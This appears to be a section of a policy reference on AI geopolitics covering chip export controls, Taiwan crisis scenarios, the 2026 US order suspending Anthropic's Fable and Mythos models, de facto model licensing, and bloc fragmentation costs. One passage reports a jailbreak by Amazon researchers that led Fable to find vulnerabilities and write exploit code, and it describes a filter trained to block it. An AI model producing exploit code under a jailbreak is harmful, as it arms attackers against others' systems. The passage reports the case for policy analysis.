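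China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, a day after the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, China began requiring licences to export several rare earths. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the resulting shortages threatened factory production in the United States and Europe. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week in May for lack of magnets, which suggests that some manufacturers had less than two months' stock.

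The dispute escalated on 30 September 2025, when the United States published its "affiliates rule". American exporters need a licence to sell to companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but a listed company could often buy through an unlisted subsidiary. The new rule automatically covered any company at least 50% owned by listed companies, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). The rule combined the shares of all listed owners, so it would cover a company owned 30% by one listed firm and 20% by another.

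China responded on 9 October with much broader controls. It planned to require licences for some foreign-made products if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of their value, and to review applications involving advanced chips case by case. The United States had long used the same approach to control chips made abroad with American technology. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, but he and Xi agreed a truce in South Korea in late October. In November both governments suspended their new rules for a year, and China also suspended its gallium ban.

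Both governments extended those suspensions, which were due to end in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the US end date from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. China extended its pause on the October 2025 controls to the same date, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). On 24 November, China also extended its suspension of the gallium ban to 27 January 2027, as People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports.

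Even with these extensions, China restricts trade. It still bans sales of materials with military uses to the American military, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). It has suspended a ban on sales of such goods to 16 American organisations, but Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that exporters must still apply for a licence to sell to any of them. The November 2025 truce also left the April 2025 licensing system in place, so China could slow its exports by taking longer to process applications.

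China's controls gave it bargaining power, since the United States suspended the affiliates rule as part of the deal. But the controls didn't stop the United States from issuing the remote-access rule for AI chips a year later, or noticeably interrupt production of those chips. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November without settling their disputes over export controls, and they expect to meet again in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If they reach no agreement, the affiliates rule will return automatically after 10 January.

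### What a blockade or invasion of Taiwan would cost

Taiwan had 62% of the world's capacity for the most advanced processor chips in 2024, according to a February 2026 Bloomberg Economics report in Insurance Journal. The report estimates how much economies would shrink in the first year of several scenarios.

| Scenario | Assumed fall in production | World | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
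| War between the United States and China | Outside China, 75% for advanced electronics and 65% for other industries that use chips | 9.6% | 6.6% | 11% |
| Full blockade | 60% for advanced electronics and 30% for industries that use older chips | 5.3% | 3.2% | 8.9% |
| Rising tension without a major crisis | No chip cut-off, only small trade disruptions | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Bloomberg estimates that the war would cost the world about $10.6 trillion. It assumes that all trade between the United States and China stops, the fighting stays in the Asia-Pacific and nobody uses nuclear weapons. It also assumes that each crisis lasts a year, although it thinks a war might last a few months and a blockade would probably end much sooner.

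These estimates could be too high if companies have larger stockpiles than expected, or too low because the model leaves out a Chinese ban on mineral exports and may understate a crash in AI shares. If every industry that needs chips stopped completely, the war would cost more than 15% of world output.

A newer Bloomberg estimate, cited in *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem* (Leonard, 2026), puts the worldwide loss from a war at a little over 8%. Germany would lose about 14%, roughly twice as much as the United States or China. China's estimated loss fell from 11% to around 7% in four months, so none of these figures should be taken as precise.

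AI services would keep running on the chips they already have, but new ones would quickly become scarce. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, so each month without supply from Taiwan would mean almost 500,000 fewer chips. Bloomberg expects chip stocks to run out within weeks, and factories left idle by a blockade could take months to resume exports.

Bloomberg gives both scenarios a low probability and considers rising tension the most likely outcome. A blockade would also hurt China, which moves about $1.3 trillion of its trade through the Taiwan Strait, according to IANS's *China to face huge economic costs if Taiwan Strait is blocked* (2026). For *Lights Out?*, the think tank CSIS ran 26 wargames of a blockade and found that it could easily grow into a large war and that China could do serious harm by targeting Taiwan's energy supply. Taiwan gets about a third of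 its liquefied natural gas from Qatar, so the Iran war also put pressure on that supply.

China has been increasing pressure on Taiwan at sea. Blanchard's *China Coast Guard harassing merchant ships* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Chinese coast guard began asking merchant ships east of Taiwan for their origin and destination, and claimed jurisdiction over them. The patrols continued into late November. Xinhua's *China Coast Guard patrols waters east of Taiwan Island* (2026) calls them routine law enforcement, while Taiwan's government says they violate international law, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan condemns post-election Chinese coast guard patrol* (2026). Bloomberg's blockade scenario could begin similarly, with coast guard ships enforcing Chinese law around the island. The patrols have not visibly affected chip exports, which mostly leave by air.

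### How much could factories elsewhere replace?

Today, TSMC's factories abroad could replace only a small part of Taiwan's AI chip production. The company's first Arizona plant makes advanced processors, including Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but in late 2025 those chips still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging. TSMC has said that Arizona will have about 30% of the company's capacity for its most advanced chips once it finishes all its planned plants there, but losing Taiwan would still remove most of the rest.

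TSMC's first Japanese plant makes older kinds of chips, and so will its German plant, which it planned to open in 2027. These chips are useful for cars and factory equipment but can't replace AI accelerators. Bloomberg estimates that a Taiwan crisis would put up to 1.9 million cars made by German companies at risk in 2026, but only about a million in 2030, as chip production grows in the United States and Europe. AI developers will probably have to wait longer for similar protection.

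Governments would also compete for the remaining chips. Leonard reports that European officials once held an exercise in which Taiwan's chip exports fell by half. The officials were confident that their economies would survive, but representatives of Taiwan and the United States then told them that the Americans would get all the remaining chips, because Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence.

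## Can a government or company cut off access to an AI model?

A government or a developer can make a closed model unavailable within hours, because customers have no copy of it. In June 2026, an American order about foreigners led Anthropic to switch off its two best models for everyone. Companies also refuse customers from certain countries, and governments ban foreign models from government offices or app stores. These measures do little to stop people from using an open-weight model they have already downloaded.

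### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The restriction applied to foreign nationals abroad, in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* cites a Bloomberg report on the letter.

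Willison (2026) ran a program that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute that evening. Fable last replied at 9:57 pm, and the next request failed at 9:59 pm, just over four and a half hours after the letter arrived. The error message used code 404, which means "not found", rather than the code for legal restrictions. It linked to Anthropic's statement and suggested an older model, Opus 4.8. That model and the rest of Anthropic's models kept working.

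On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly lifted the block by allowing more than 100 American companies and government agencies to use Mythos (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, but not Fable. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July.

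Foreign customers lost access to Fable for almost three weeks. Foreign organisations in Project Glasswing were worse off than American ones because the June exemption excluded them. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to its international partners.

### Why Americans lost access too

Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export, known as a "deemed export." The order therefore applied to a Canadian engineer working in Chicago, unless she was a permanent resident. It also restricted sending the models out of the country, so giving an American customer in Paris access might have violated it.

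Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where a customer is, and a payment card shows which bank issued it, but neither shows citizenship. Many people also use Claude through another company's software and never open an account with Anthropic. Collecting customers' passports would have taken far longer than one evening. Because criminal charges were possible, switching the models off for everyone was probably the only safe way to comply.

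### What was the order for?

Kim (2026) reports in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* that the letter cited a risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the letter gave no specific details.

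The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, said this enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused. Neither of Anthropic's posts mentions such a request.

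Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed only routine defensive work. It tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all of them could write the same exploit. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from that result, and its first statement had mentioned only "minor", already known vulnerabilities, not the exploit code. But if the tests are right, withdrawing Fable took little away from attackers that they couldn't get from other models.

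Officials might still have feared that a similar trick would unlock Mythos's more dangerous abilities, since both are built on the same underlying model. That fear would be a better reason for acting quickly than the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, but it wouldn't explain why the order also cut off vetted American partners who were using Mythos to defend their systems.

The government published no conditions for lifting the order. In its 26 June letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), it noted that Anthropic had committed to work with officials on "protocols and standards and releases". Anthropic promised government testers early access to its most capable models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research, but it does not call these commitments conditions.

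Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The filter blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the settlement still slightly inconveniences users.

### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence, which takes effect without public consultation. According to Just Security, the department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never to restrict access to an AI model.

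*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries. Mayer Brown says nobody had used these grounds before to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

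The order also treated a customer who sends a prompt and reads the answer as having received an export. But the weights never leave the developer's servers, and the department had long held that using software remotely is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that in 2016 the department said potential access alone does not count as releasing technology.

The government could reply that a model's answers give away its abilities, since a rival can use them for distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this with compiled software, the form of a program that a computer runs. The rules exclude compiled software from deemed exports, even though an expert can laboriously work back from it to the original code. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests another argument, that a particular answer might itself be controlled technology if it helps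 someone build a cyberweapon. This argument is better, but it supports restricting dangerous answers and is much harder to apply to a foreigner who wants a contract summarised.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, called the order's legal framework "facially plausible" before the letter became public. After it did, Harvard Law Review called the idea that each exchange releases the model's technology "a considerable stretch". Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The government lifted it a week later, so the courts may never settle the question. The November rule on renting computing power avoids the issue by regulating the chips.

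### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary framework

On 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order on reviewing advanced models. It asks developers to give the government access to "covered frontier models" up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*. Officials would use classified tests to measure the models' hacking abilities. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) notes that the order did not define "covered frontier models".

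OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day some Americans regained access to Mythos. At the government's request, it limited the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI also said such a process shouldn't become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the government had cleared a broad release.

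Anthropic's customers could at least challenge an order in court, but OpenAI's customers had nothing comparable to challenge because OpenAI had formally agreed to the delay.

Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, October 2026) and sets out the argument more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026). He writes that no single step created a licence, but that officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. What happened to Anthropic may discourage other developers from refusing to comply.

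HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that the administration calls the framework voluntary. The executive order supports this by stating that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or "preclearance". But Lutnick said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", wording that an official might also use for a licence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the controls on Anthropic and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

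The executive order does not make it an offence to release a model without permission, as an ordinary licensing law would, so the government is right about the order's text. Conner is more convincing about how the order works in practice, at least for models with strong hacking capabilities. A developer can decline a review, but the department can then stop foreign access with a letter, and Anthropic's experience suggests that this would stop American access too.

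By October the administration had still not published the framework. Outsiders can't tell which models the system covers, whereas a developer seeking an ordinary licence can read the rules and prepare an application. Conner worries that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a model, or hold back a company while favouring its competitor. He doesn't claim that either has happened, but the secrecy would make them hard to detect. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk.

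### Controlling the weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models abroad, but foreign customers could still have used those models over the internet.

The rule covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. An H200 chip working at 40% of its top 16-bit speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, so training such a model would take

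10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) ÷ 3,600 ≈ 70 million chip-hours,

or 25 times what DeepSeek reported for V3. Companies from close allies such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom could have received the weights without a licence if they stored them securely. For companies based elsewhere, officials would have presumed against approval, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Companies had to comply from 15 May 2025, but the Trump administration announced two days earlier that it would not enforce the rule.

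The rule exempted open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one. Export law generally does not restrict published technology, and requiring a licence to export a file that anyone can download would achieve little.

Recalling a published model file is nearly impossible because the developer doesn't know who has a copy. Users also publish smaller or modified versions. A government can order a site like Hugging Face to take down a model, but the order doesn't remove copies on private servers in other countries.

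*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help "at the right chokepoints". Plausible chokepoints include the chips needed to run a very large model and the moment before a model is published. American officials have limited freedom to intervene before publication, however. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

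### Bans by region, ownership and origin

Developers and governments had restricted access to models well before June 2026, usually with more limited aims.

| Who acted | What they restricted | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2024 | Use of its programming interface from unsupported places, including mainland China and Hong Kong | Enforcing its list of supported countries |
| Italy's privacy regulator, January 2025 | DeepSeek's handling of Italian users' data | Too little information about what happened to the data |
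| Taiwan, early 2025 | DeepSeek in government agencies and other public bodies | Data could reach China |
| Australia, February 2025 | DeepSeek on federal government devices | National security |
| South Korea's privacy regulator, February to April 2025 | New downloads of DeepSeek's app | Privacy failings |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Sales to companies majority-owned from unsupported places such as China | National security |

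OpenAI gave its Chinese users about two weeks' notice before blocking their access, and Chinese AI developers immediately offered them discounts and help with switching. The ban was incomplete. Microsoft said its own service for Chinese customers, which included OpenAI's models, had not changed.

Blocking access by location doesn't stop a Chinese company from using a model through its office in Singapore. Anthropic's 2025 policy therefore excludes any company that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from an unsupported region. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data with intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to advance their own models, including through distillation. The policy is much easier to enforce against a company that signs a contract in its own name than against one that buys access through resellers. The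 largest copying campaigns that Anthropic has described came after the ban.

Most government bans on DeepSeek concerned its app and online service, which stored users' data in China. Several American states and federal agencies barred it from official devices, but most of the bans left private citizens free to use it. Italy went further, and the app disappeared from the country's app stores, although DeepSeek argued that Italian law didn't apply to it.

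The bans did little to limit access to DeepSeek's open weights. A company in Rome or Sydney can run them on its own servers without sending data to China. This removes the main privacy concern but not the risk of a hidden backdoor.

China restricts foreign models more broadly. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow content rules, and those whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment. The authorities can block foreign services that don't comply. ChatGPT and Claude are unavailable in China both because of these restrictions and because their makers don't offer them there.

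China also has a list of technologies that companies need permission to export. In 2020 it added several kinds of AI, including the personalised recommendation technology behind apps like TikTok, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok. It doesn't appear to have used the list to stop developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot from publishing their models' weights. If it did so in future, foreign users could keep the models they already had but would miss later versions.

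### Acting fast without explaining why

Speed matters when a model can find and exploit unknown security holes, because an attacker could do a lot of damage in the months it takes to issue an ordinary regulation. A government may also be unable to publish the details of a jailbreak without helping others use it. The July break-in at Hugging Face showed that the danger is real, although OpenAI had switched off some safeguards on the models involved.

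Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models but objects to the lack of a transparent process based on law and technical evidence. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* also calls for Congress to write rules that bind both current and future administrations. Conner would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, but with mandatory disclosure, a right to go to court and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision.

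The government could still have responded quickly in June under these limits. It could have kept the jailbreak secret while telling customers what kind of risk it was investigating and when it would review the order. Without a date or criteria, customers had to decide that weekend whether to wait or rebuild their software around another model. The order also harmed security by interrupting Mythos users' defensive work.

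Excluding foreigners also conflicts with the administration's programme to export American AI. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, told Axios that the order showed the strategy behind that programme was "no longer relevant" to decision makers (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). An American developer can't promise foreign buyers that Washington will let it fulfil their contracts.

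### What it meant for allies

The order restricted allied governments as much as rival ones, because "foreign person" in American export law includes foreign governments. It made no exception for Britain, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release. The AI Diffusion Rule, by contrast, had given close allies much easier access to closed weights than it gave other countries.

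No allied government appears to have retaliated or introduced a matching control. Allies had little to retaliate with because the strongest closed models were American, and the interruption was over in three weeks. They still don't know how the unpublished framework will affect them. Conner asks whether it stops American developers from sharing models with other governments, which could prevent allies from testing a model before their own citizens use it. In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy (2026) treats the American rules as a problem for AI sovereignty, a country's ability to use AI without another state's permission. Sovereignty is also the usual argument for national AI programmes.

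## Is the AI supply chain splitting into rival blocs, and what would that cost?

American and Chinese AI chips increasingly sell in separate markets, and cloud computing has begun to divide too. The two sides still share much of their software and most technical standards, and they use each other's open-weight models. Many governments are also paying to depend less on foreign AI, which can make supply safer if they add suppliers or riskier if they shut suppliers out.

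### Adding suppliers and shutting them out

Fragmentation splits a shared supply chain into separate blocs that trade little with each other, whereas diversification adds suppliers within an open market. The two are easy to confuse because both usually involve new factories in new countries.

The concentration index from the start of this reference shows the difference. Suppose four equal chip makers sell to the whole world, giving an index of 4 × 25² = 2,500. If a fifth maker of the same size enters, the index falls to 5 × 20² = 2,000, and every buyer has one more alternative. If the original four instead split into two closed blocs of two, each buyer can choose between only two makers and faces an index of 2 × 50² = 5,000, even though no factory has closed and the worldwide figures have not changed.

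A useful measure of fragmentation starts with what a particular buyer can legally and practically get. Huawei's AI chips, for example, have increased the number of suppliers worldwide, but most American or European companies could not use them.

### Five layers

| Layer | What to measure | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | How much of one side's computing power comes from the other side's chips | Splitting, though China can't yet supply itself |
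| Chip software | Whether the same program runs on both sides' chips | Split close to the chip, shared above it |
| Cloud | How much computing power one side may rent from the other | Starting to split |
| Models | Whether people on one side can run the other side's models | Closed models mostly split, open-weight models shared |
| Technical standards | Whether both sides write and use the same ones | Mostly shared |

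Legal trade in chips is shrinking faster than China's dependence on them. Nvidia has lost much of its Chinese market, but smuggled and rented chips are still expected to provide nearly half of Chinese AI companies' computing power at the end of 2026.

Each chip maker supplies its own low-level software, CUDA for Nvidia and CANN for Huawei, and code tuned for one doesn't run on the other. Most developers work a level higher, in free toolkits such as PyTorch that hide many of these differences. Huawei joined the foundation that runs PyTorch in 2023, and DeepSeek has released models with code for both companies' chips. AI software would be much closer to splitting if PyTorch stopped supporting Chinese chips, or if Chinese developers stopped supporting Nvidia's.

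The remote-access rule now requires a licence for the largest cloud rentals of American chips to Chinese companies. How far the two sides separate depends on how many licences officials grant, which should become clearer after the February deadline for existing rentals.

Technical standards have split the least. American and Chinese delegates sit on the same international committee for AI standards, and memory makers in both countries build to the same specifications. Chinese companies including Alibaba also support the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting models to outside tools. The main exception is the links that join many accelerators into one machine, for which Nvidia and Huawei each promote their own design.

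### China's draft controls on models

Models are the part of the AI supply chain that could change soonest. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would cover running a model that contains restricted technology on servers abroad, but not foreigners' use of the same model through a website, app or programming interface.

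This is almost the reverse of the American approach. The June order to Anthropic treated a foreigner's use of a model as an export. Beijing is content to let foreigners send questions to a Chinese server but wants a say over where the technology itself goes. The Chinese approach is easier to enforce, because a developer knows whether it has installed a model in another country but often doesn't know its users' nationality. It also leaves foreign users dependent on servers that China could order offline.

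The draft is lenient towards open-weight models. It excludes technology that is already public and offers automatic licences for open-source releases (ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026)). DeepSeek and MiniMax have already completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. Neither company immediately commented (AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026)).

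Even automatic licences require a registration system, which the government can later make stricter. Reuters reported in July that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Public comment on the draft closed on 15 November. If the final rules keep the exemptions, little will change for foreign companies that download Chinese models. If Beijing drops them, those companies could start to lose access to the most widely shared layer of the supply chain.

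### The American export programme

The United States wants other countries to build their AI on American technology. An executive order of July 2025 set up a programme to export it in complete packages of hardware, data, models, security and applications. According to Stan's *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI 'national champions'* (2026), the programme aims to win business from Chinese rivals by making American products easier to buy together.

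The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026) confirms that groups of companies submitted 78 applications by the end of June. That was three times the number officials had expected, and some warned that they had too few staff for the work (*US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026)). On 16 November the Commerce Department chose the first 33 groups. Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026) reports that American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu", and that chosen packages get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal loans. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.) Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for help with a single deal without offering every layer.

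It is too early to judge the programme by its results, because being selected does not guarantee a sale. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using the programme to approve deals that companies would have made anyway. The choice of Salesforce lends their warning some support, since the company says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. The programme would add more if it brought American AI to buyers who would otherwise have bought from Huawei or not bought at all.

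Three days after the announcement, the remote-access rule began requiring licences for chips sent to five more countries, which made faster reviews more valuable. The same department is therefore making some exports harder while offering chosen companies faster reviews.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led partnership on supply chains for AI, from minerals to data centres. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge, calls it "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy", according to Prokerala's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026). Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands joined at its second summit in June 2026, bringing the number of supporting countries to over 20 (*US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026)). Of the three, the Netherlands matters most for chips because it licenses ASML's exports.

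The United States also promised $50 million in foreign assistance and announced Pax Pass, a scheme to verify valuable AI cargo and speed up its shipment, starting in Panama. If Pax Pass works, it could make smuggling harder as well, because verified servers are more difficult to divert.

In mid-November ten countries, including the United States and India, signed a further declaration in San Francisco on protecting AI supply chains (Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026)). It creates five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). It is still unclear who will pay for a proposed $250 million fund and who will oversee its spending (Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026)). The full amount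 would buy only about 8,000 accelerators at $30,000 each, so Pax Silica's influence will come mostly from coordinating its members' rules.

For now, Pax Silica looks more like diversification than fragmentation, because members can still trade with China. That would change if the working groups agreed on common lists of banned suppliers.

### China's hardware and diplomacy

China's hardware programme has gone further than any other attempt to replace American chips, but the memory shortage leaves Huawei with few chips to sell abroad.

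China's AI diplomacy does not depend on chips. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed a treaty in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), President Xi presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South, and its founding agreement commits it to making AI beneficial, safe and fair.

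Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years (China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026)). That is a modest start, but a developing country that can't afford a large data centre may get more immediate use from trained engineers and a free Chinese model than from an American package it has to buy.

WAICO could contribute to a split if its members adopted their own technical standards. However, it is not a trading bloc, and nothing in its stated aims stops members from buying American technology.

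### Europe, the Gulf and India

The European Union wants to produce 20% of the world's chips by 2030, but its auditors reported in 2025 that the European Commission forecast only 11.7%. The EU also plans to build up to five AI "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Europe doesn't make such chips, and its fastest supercomputer, JUPITER in Germany, runs on about 24,000 Nvidia chips.

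The Gulf states have money and energy but need American permission to buy Nvidia's best chips. In November 2025, the US government approved sales of up to 35,000 of them to each of two companies, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia. G42 had earlier removed Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese investments to keep its access to American technology. The Iranian strikes have since shown that the Gulf's plans are also vulnerable to military attack, which export licences do not prevent.

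In 2024, India approved a national AI programme worth about $1.25 billion. By 2025 it had arranged for Indian researchers and start-ups to rent over 38,000 processors at subsidised prices. Most of these processors were foreign, and India's first large chip factory will make older types of chip that can't replace them.

These programmes give governments more control over where AI runs and who gets to use it. A French or Indian data centre would have kept open-weight models running through the American order of June 2026. But all three plans still depend on Nvidia and TSMC for chips.

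### Buying from both sides

Many countries want to use American chips and low-priced Chinese models without having to choose between the United States and China. This is still fairly workable. For example, a company in Jakarta can run a Chinese open-weight model on Nvidia chips in its own building, so neither government can switch the model off remotely.

Indonesia, like Brazil, is a founding member of WAICO and one of the five countries on the new American licence list. The list is meant to address the risk that chips will be diverted, and there is no public evidence that joining WAICO affected it. Even so, the list puts pressure on Indonesian data centres, which now have to consider whether a large Chinese tenant will make their next shipment from Nvidia harder to license.

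Choosing Chinese hardware also carries legal risk. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could breach American export rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. A few days later a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system with 3,000 Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the statement within about a day.

A buyer can choose a complete American package, which is the simplest to run but exposes every layer to decisions in Washington. A complete Chinese package exposes every layer to decisions in Beijing, and Huawei may not be able to deliver it. Mixing the two spreads the risk but requires engineers who can make the parts work together, and the buyer can still lose access to either half. Mixing seems best for a government that can afford the engineers, as long as neither side demands exclusivity. A poorer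 country may have to accept whichever package comes with a loan.

### The price of paying twice

A model costs a great deal to develop but, like other software, can serve many users once it exists. Suppose development costs $5 billion and the model has 1 billion users. The cost per user is

$5 billion ÷ 1 billion = $5.

If two blocs of 500 million users each develop their own, each user's share is

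$5 billion ÷ 500 million = $10,

and the world has spent $10 billion to get much the same thing twice. Blocs are rarely equal, though. If one has 800 million users and the other 200 million, the shares are $6.25 and $25, so the smaller bloc pays four times as much per person.

This example exaggerates the cost of a split. It leaves out running costs, which depend on the number of users, so a split wouldn't double them. If it costs $50 a year to serve each user, doubling the development cost per user from $5 to $10 raises the first year's total from $55 to $60, or 9%. The example also assumes that an open market would have only one developer, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already pay separately to develop similar models. Duplication is much more wasteful in chipmaking, where China has to repeat decades of ASML's work to get its own extreme ultraviolet machines.

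Góes and Bekkers (2022) modelled a split of the whole economy in a World Trade Organization paper, *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation*. They divided the world into an eastern and a western bloc according to how similar countries' foreign policies were, then raised the cost of trade between the blocs until that trade nearly stopped. In their model, companies learn from the foreign parts and machines they buy, so less trade also means fewer new ideas. Some regions lost as much as 12% of their economic welfare compared with a world that stayed open. Poorer regions generally lost most, because they had the most to learn from richer ones.

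The losses were much smaller when Góes and Bekkers removed the flow of ideas from the model, so the result depends heavily on the assumption that ideas travel with goods. In AI, ideas often travel without goods, since anyone can download a published paper or an open-weight model. A split confined to chips would probably cost less than the model's estimate, and one that also ended open publication could cost far more.

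Aiyar and colleagues (2023) at the International Monetary Fund reviewed a range of such models in *Geoeconomic Fragmentation and the Future of Multilateralism*. Estimated long-run losses from splitting up trade ranged from 0.2% to almost 7% of world output. Adding a technological split raised the loss to between 8% and 12% in some countries. Both papers predate most of the AI boom and cover far more than AI, so we can't use their numbers to estimate the cost of a split in the AI supply chain. They are better evidence about which countries would lose most, and those outside the two leading powers have the most reason to worry.

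### What a split could protect

Separate supply chains would have fewer points of failure in common. Suppose a component that everyone uses has a 2% chance of failing in a given year. If two blocs have fully independent versions, each with the same 2% chance, the chance that both fail in the same year is

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04%.

But the chance that at least one fails rises to almost 4%. A split would make worldwide failures much rarer but regional ones more common, and users could benefit only if the working bloc was willing to serve them.

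The calculation also requires the two supply chains to be truly independent, and at present they aren't. Chinese and American developers are paying for separate hardware and buying fewer chips from each other, but they still install many of the same free libraries, so a compromise like LiteLLM's could hit both.

A split can also increase competition. Huawei would have found it much harder to win customers from Nvidia in an open market, and Chinese developers' cheap open-weight models put pressure on American prices. Buyers gain only where they can choose between the two blocs' products. A fully closed bloc could end up with one protected supplier that charges more and has less reason to improve.

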